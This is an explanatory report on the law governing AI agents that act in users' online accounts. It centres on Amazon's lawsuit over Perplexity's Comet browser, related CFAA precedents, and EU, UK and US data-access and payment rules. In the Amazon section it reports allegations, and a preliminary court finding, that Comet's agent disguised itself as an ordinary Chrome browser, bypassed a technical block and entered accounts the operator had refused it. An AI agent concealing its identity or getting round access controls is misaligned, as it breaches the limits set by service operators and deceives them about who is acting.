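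Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tests whether a service can forbid AI agents from acting in users' accounts. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop in the user's signed-in Amazon account. Amazon sued in federal court in California in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers.

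Amazon argues that software that shops on someone's behalf must identify itself and respect a store's decision not to take part. It accuses Perplexity of disguising Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and bypassing a technical block. Perplexity argues that the agent acts for the user, with the user's login and permission, so it doesn't need separate permission from Amazon. It also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising income, since sponsored listings serve no purpose when an agent buys what it was told to buy.

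On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with users' permission but without Amazon's, and concluded that Amazon was likely to win on that point. Later that month, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the injunction on hold. Neither order was a final judgment on Amazon's claims.

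An earlier Ninth Circuit decision favours Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures had used people's Facebook logins, with their consent, to gather their contacts and messages in one place. Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but it carried on. The court held that the users' consent was no longer enough once Facebook had expressly refused access. Perplexity can reply that Comet runs on the user's own computer, whereas Power Ventures connected from its own machines. That reply is weaker the more of the agent's work happens on Perplexity's servers.

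In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), however, the same court held that collecting data from pages anyone can open without a password probably isn't access "without authorisation" under the Act. An agent that reads a restaurant's public menu is therefore much less likely to violate the Act than one that signs in to a booking site whose operator has refused it access. The operator of a public site may still have a claim for breach of its terms.

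Most of these disputes will probably end in a deal. According to Parekh, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its store in September 2026, while Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, allowed it. By late November, Amazon and Meta were in talks. Parekh sees such blocks as opening moves in a negotiation over who gets paid. Large agent companies can pay for access or offer a store customers in return, but a person running OpenClaw at home has nothing to bargain with.

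### What the law lets users demand

Some laws give people a right to obtain their data, or to have a service send it to a company they choose. The table compares three such laws.

| Law | Who has to comply | What the user can demand | Use for the dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 20 (EU) | Organisations that process the data by automated means, under consent or a contract | A machine-readable copy, normally within a month | An old copy of mail and calendar entries |
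| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(9) (EU) | The largest platforms, for the services that the European Commission has designated | Free, continuous, real-time access, including for a third party the user authorises | None for Gmail, which the Commission left out in 2023 |
| Dodd–Frank Act, section 1033 (US) | Banks and other providers of consumer finance | Account information in electronic form | The balance, to check the budget |

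Article 20 of the GDPR predates personal agents and suits people who are changing providers. It covers data the user has provided, and a service has to send that data directly to another company only where this is "technically feasible". A copy that arrives three weeks later is too old for an agent checking whether the user is free on Thursday. The transfer also must not harm the rights and freedoms of others, which matters for a mailbox because it contains other people's messages.

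Article 6(9) is much closer to what an agent needs. If it covered Gmail, Google would have to give an authorised agent continuous access to the user's data free of charge, so a fee per request would be hard to defend. But the Commission accepted Google's argument for leaving Gmail out when it designated Google Search, Maps, YouTube and several other Google services in September 2023. It also designated Amazon's marketplace, so a user in the EU can have their order history sent to an agent. The Act doesn't apply in the UK, where the user in the dinner example lives, although the UK has kept its own version of Article 20.

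Section 1033 of the Dodd–Frank Act gives US consumers a right to their financial data, and the Act defines "consumer" to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for the person. Congress wrote that definition in 2010 with people and companies in mind. One of the main disputes now is whether it covers a commercial app that the customer has authorised.

In October 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to give authorised third parties customers' data through a dedicated interface, without charging for it. The third party could collect only what it reasonably needed for the service the customer had requested, and had to renew the authorisation every year. Unlike OAuth scopes, the rule thus limited the purpose of collection as well as the type of data.

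Banks sued on the day the bureau issued the rule. Under new leadership, the bureau reopened the rule in August 2025, asking among other things who counts as a "representative" and whether banks may charge. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it finished reconsidering. The statutory right remained, but without an enforceable rule, banks had much more freedom to set the terms. A year later, according to Parekh, large banks began blocking AI agents from customers' accounts.

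All three laws in the table concern access to data, but arranging the dinner also requires the agent to act. A right to read the calendar doesn't oblige a restaurant to accept a booking from software. Payments in Europe are an exception. Under Article 66 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer with an online account can have a licensed company start a payment from it, and the bank can't require that company to sign a contract with it first. The UK has equivalent rules. An agent could use such a company to pay the restaurant's deposit, but the customer normally has to confirm the payment through the bank's security check. No comparable right exists for sending email or reserving a table, so the agent still needs the service's agreement for those steps.
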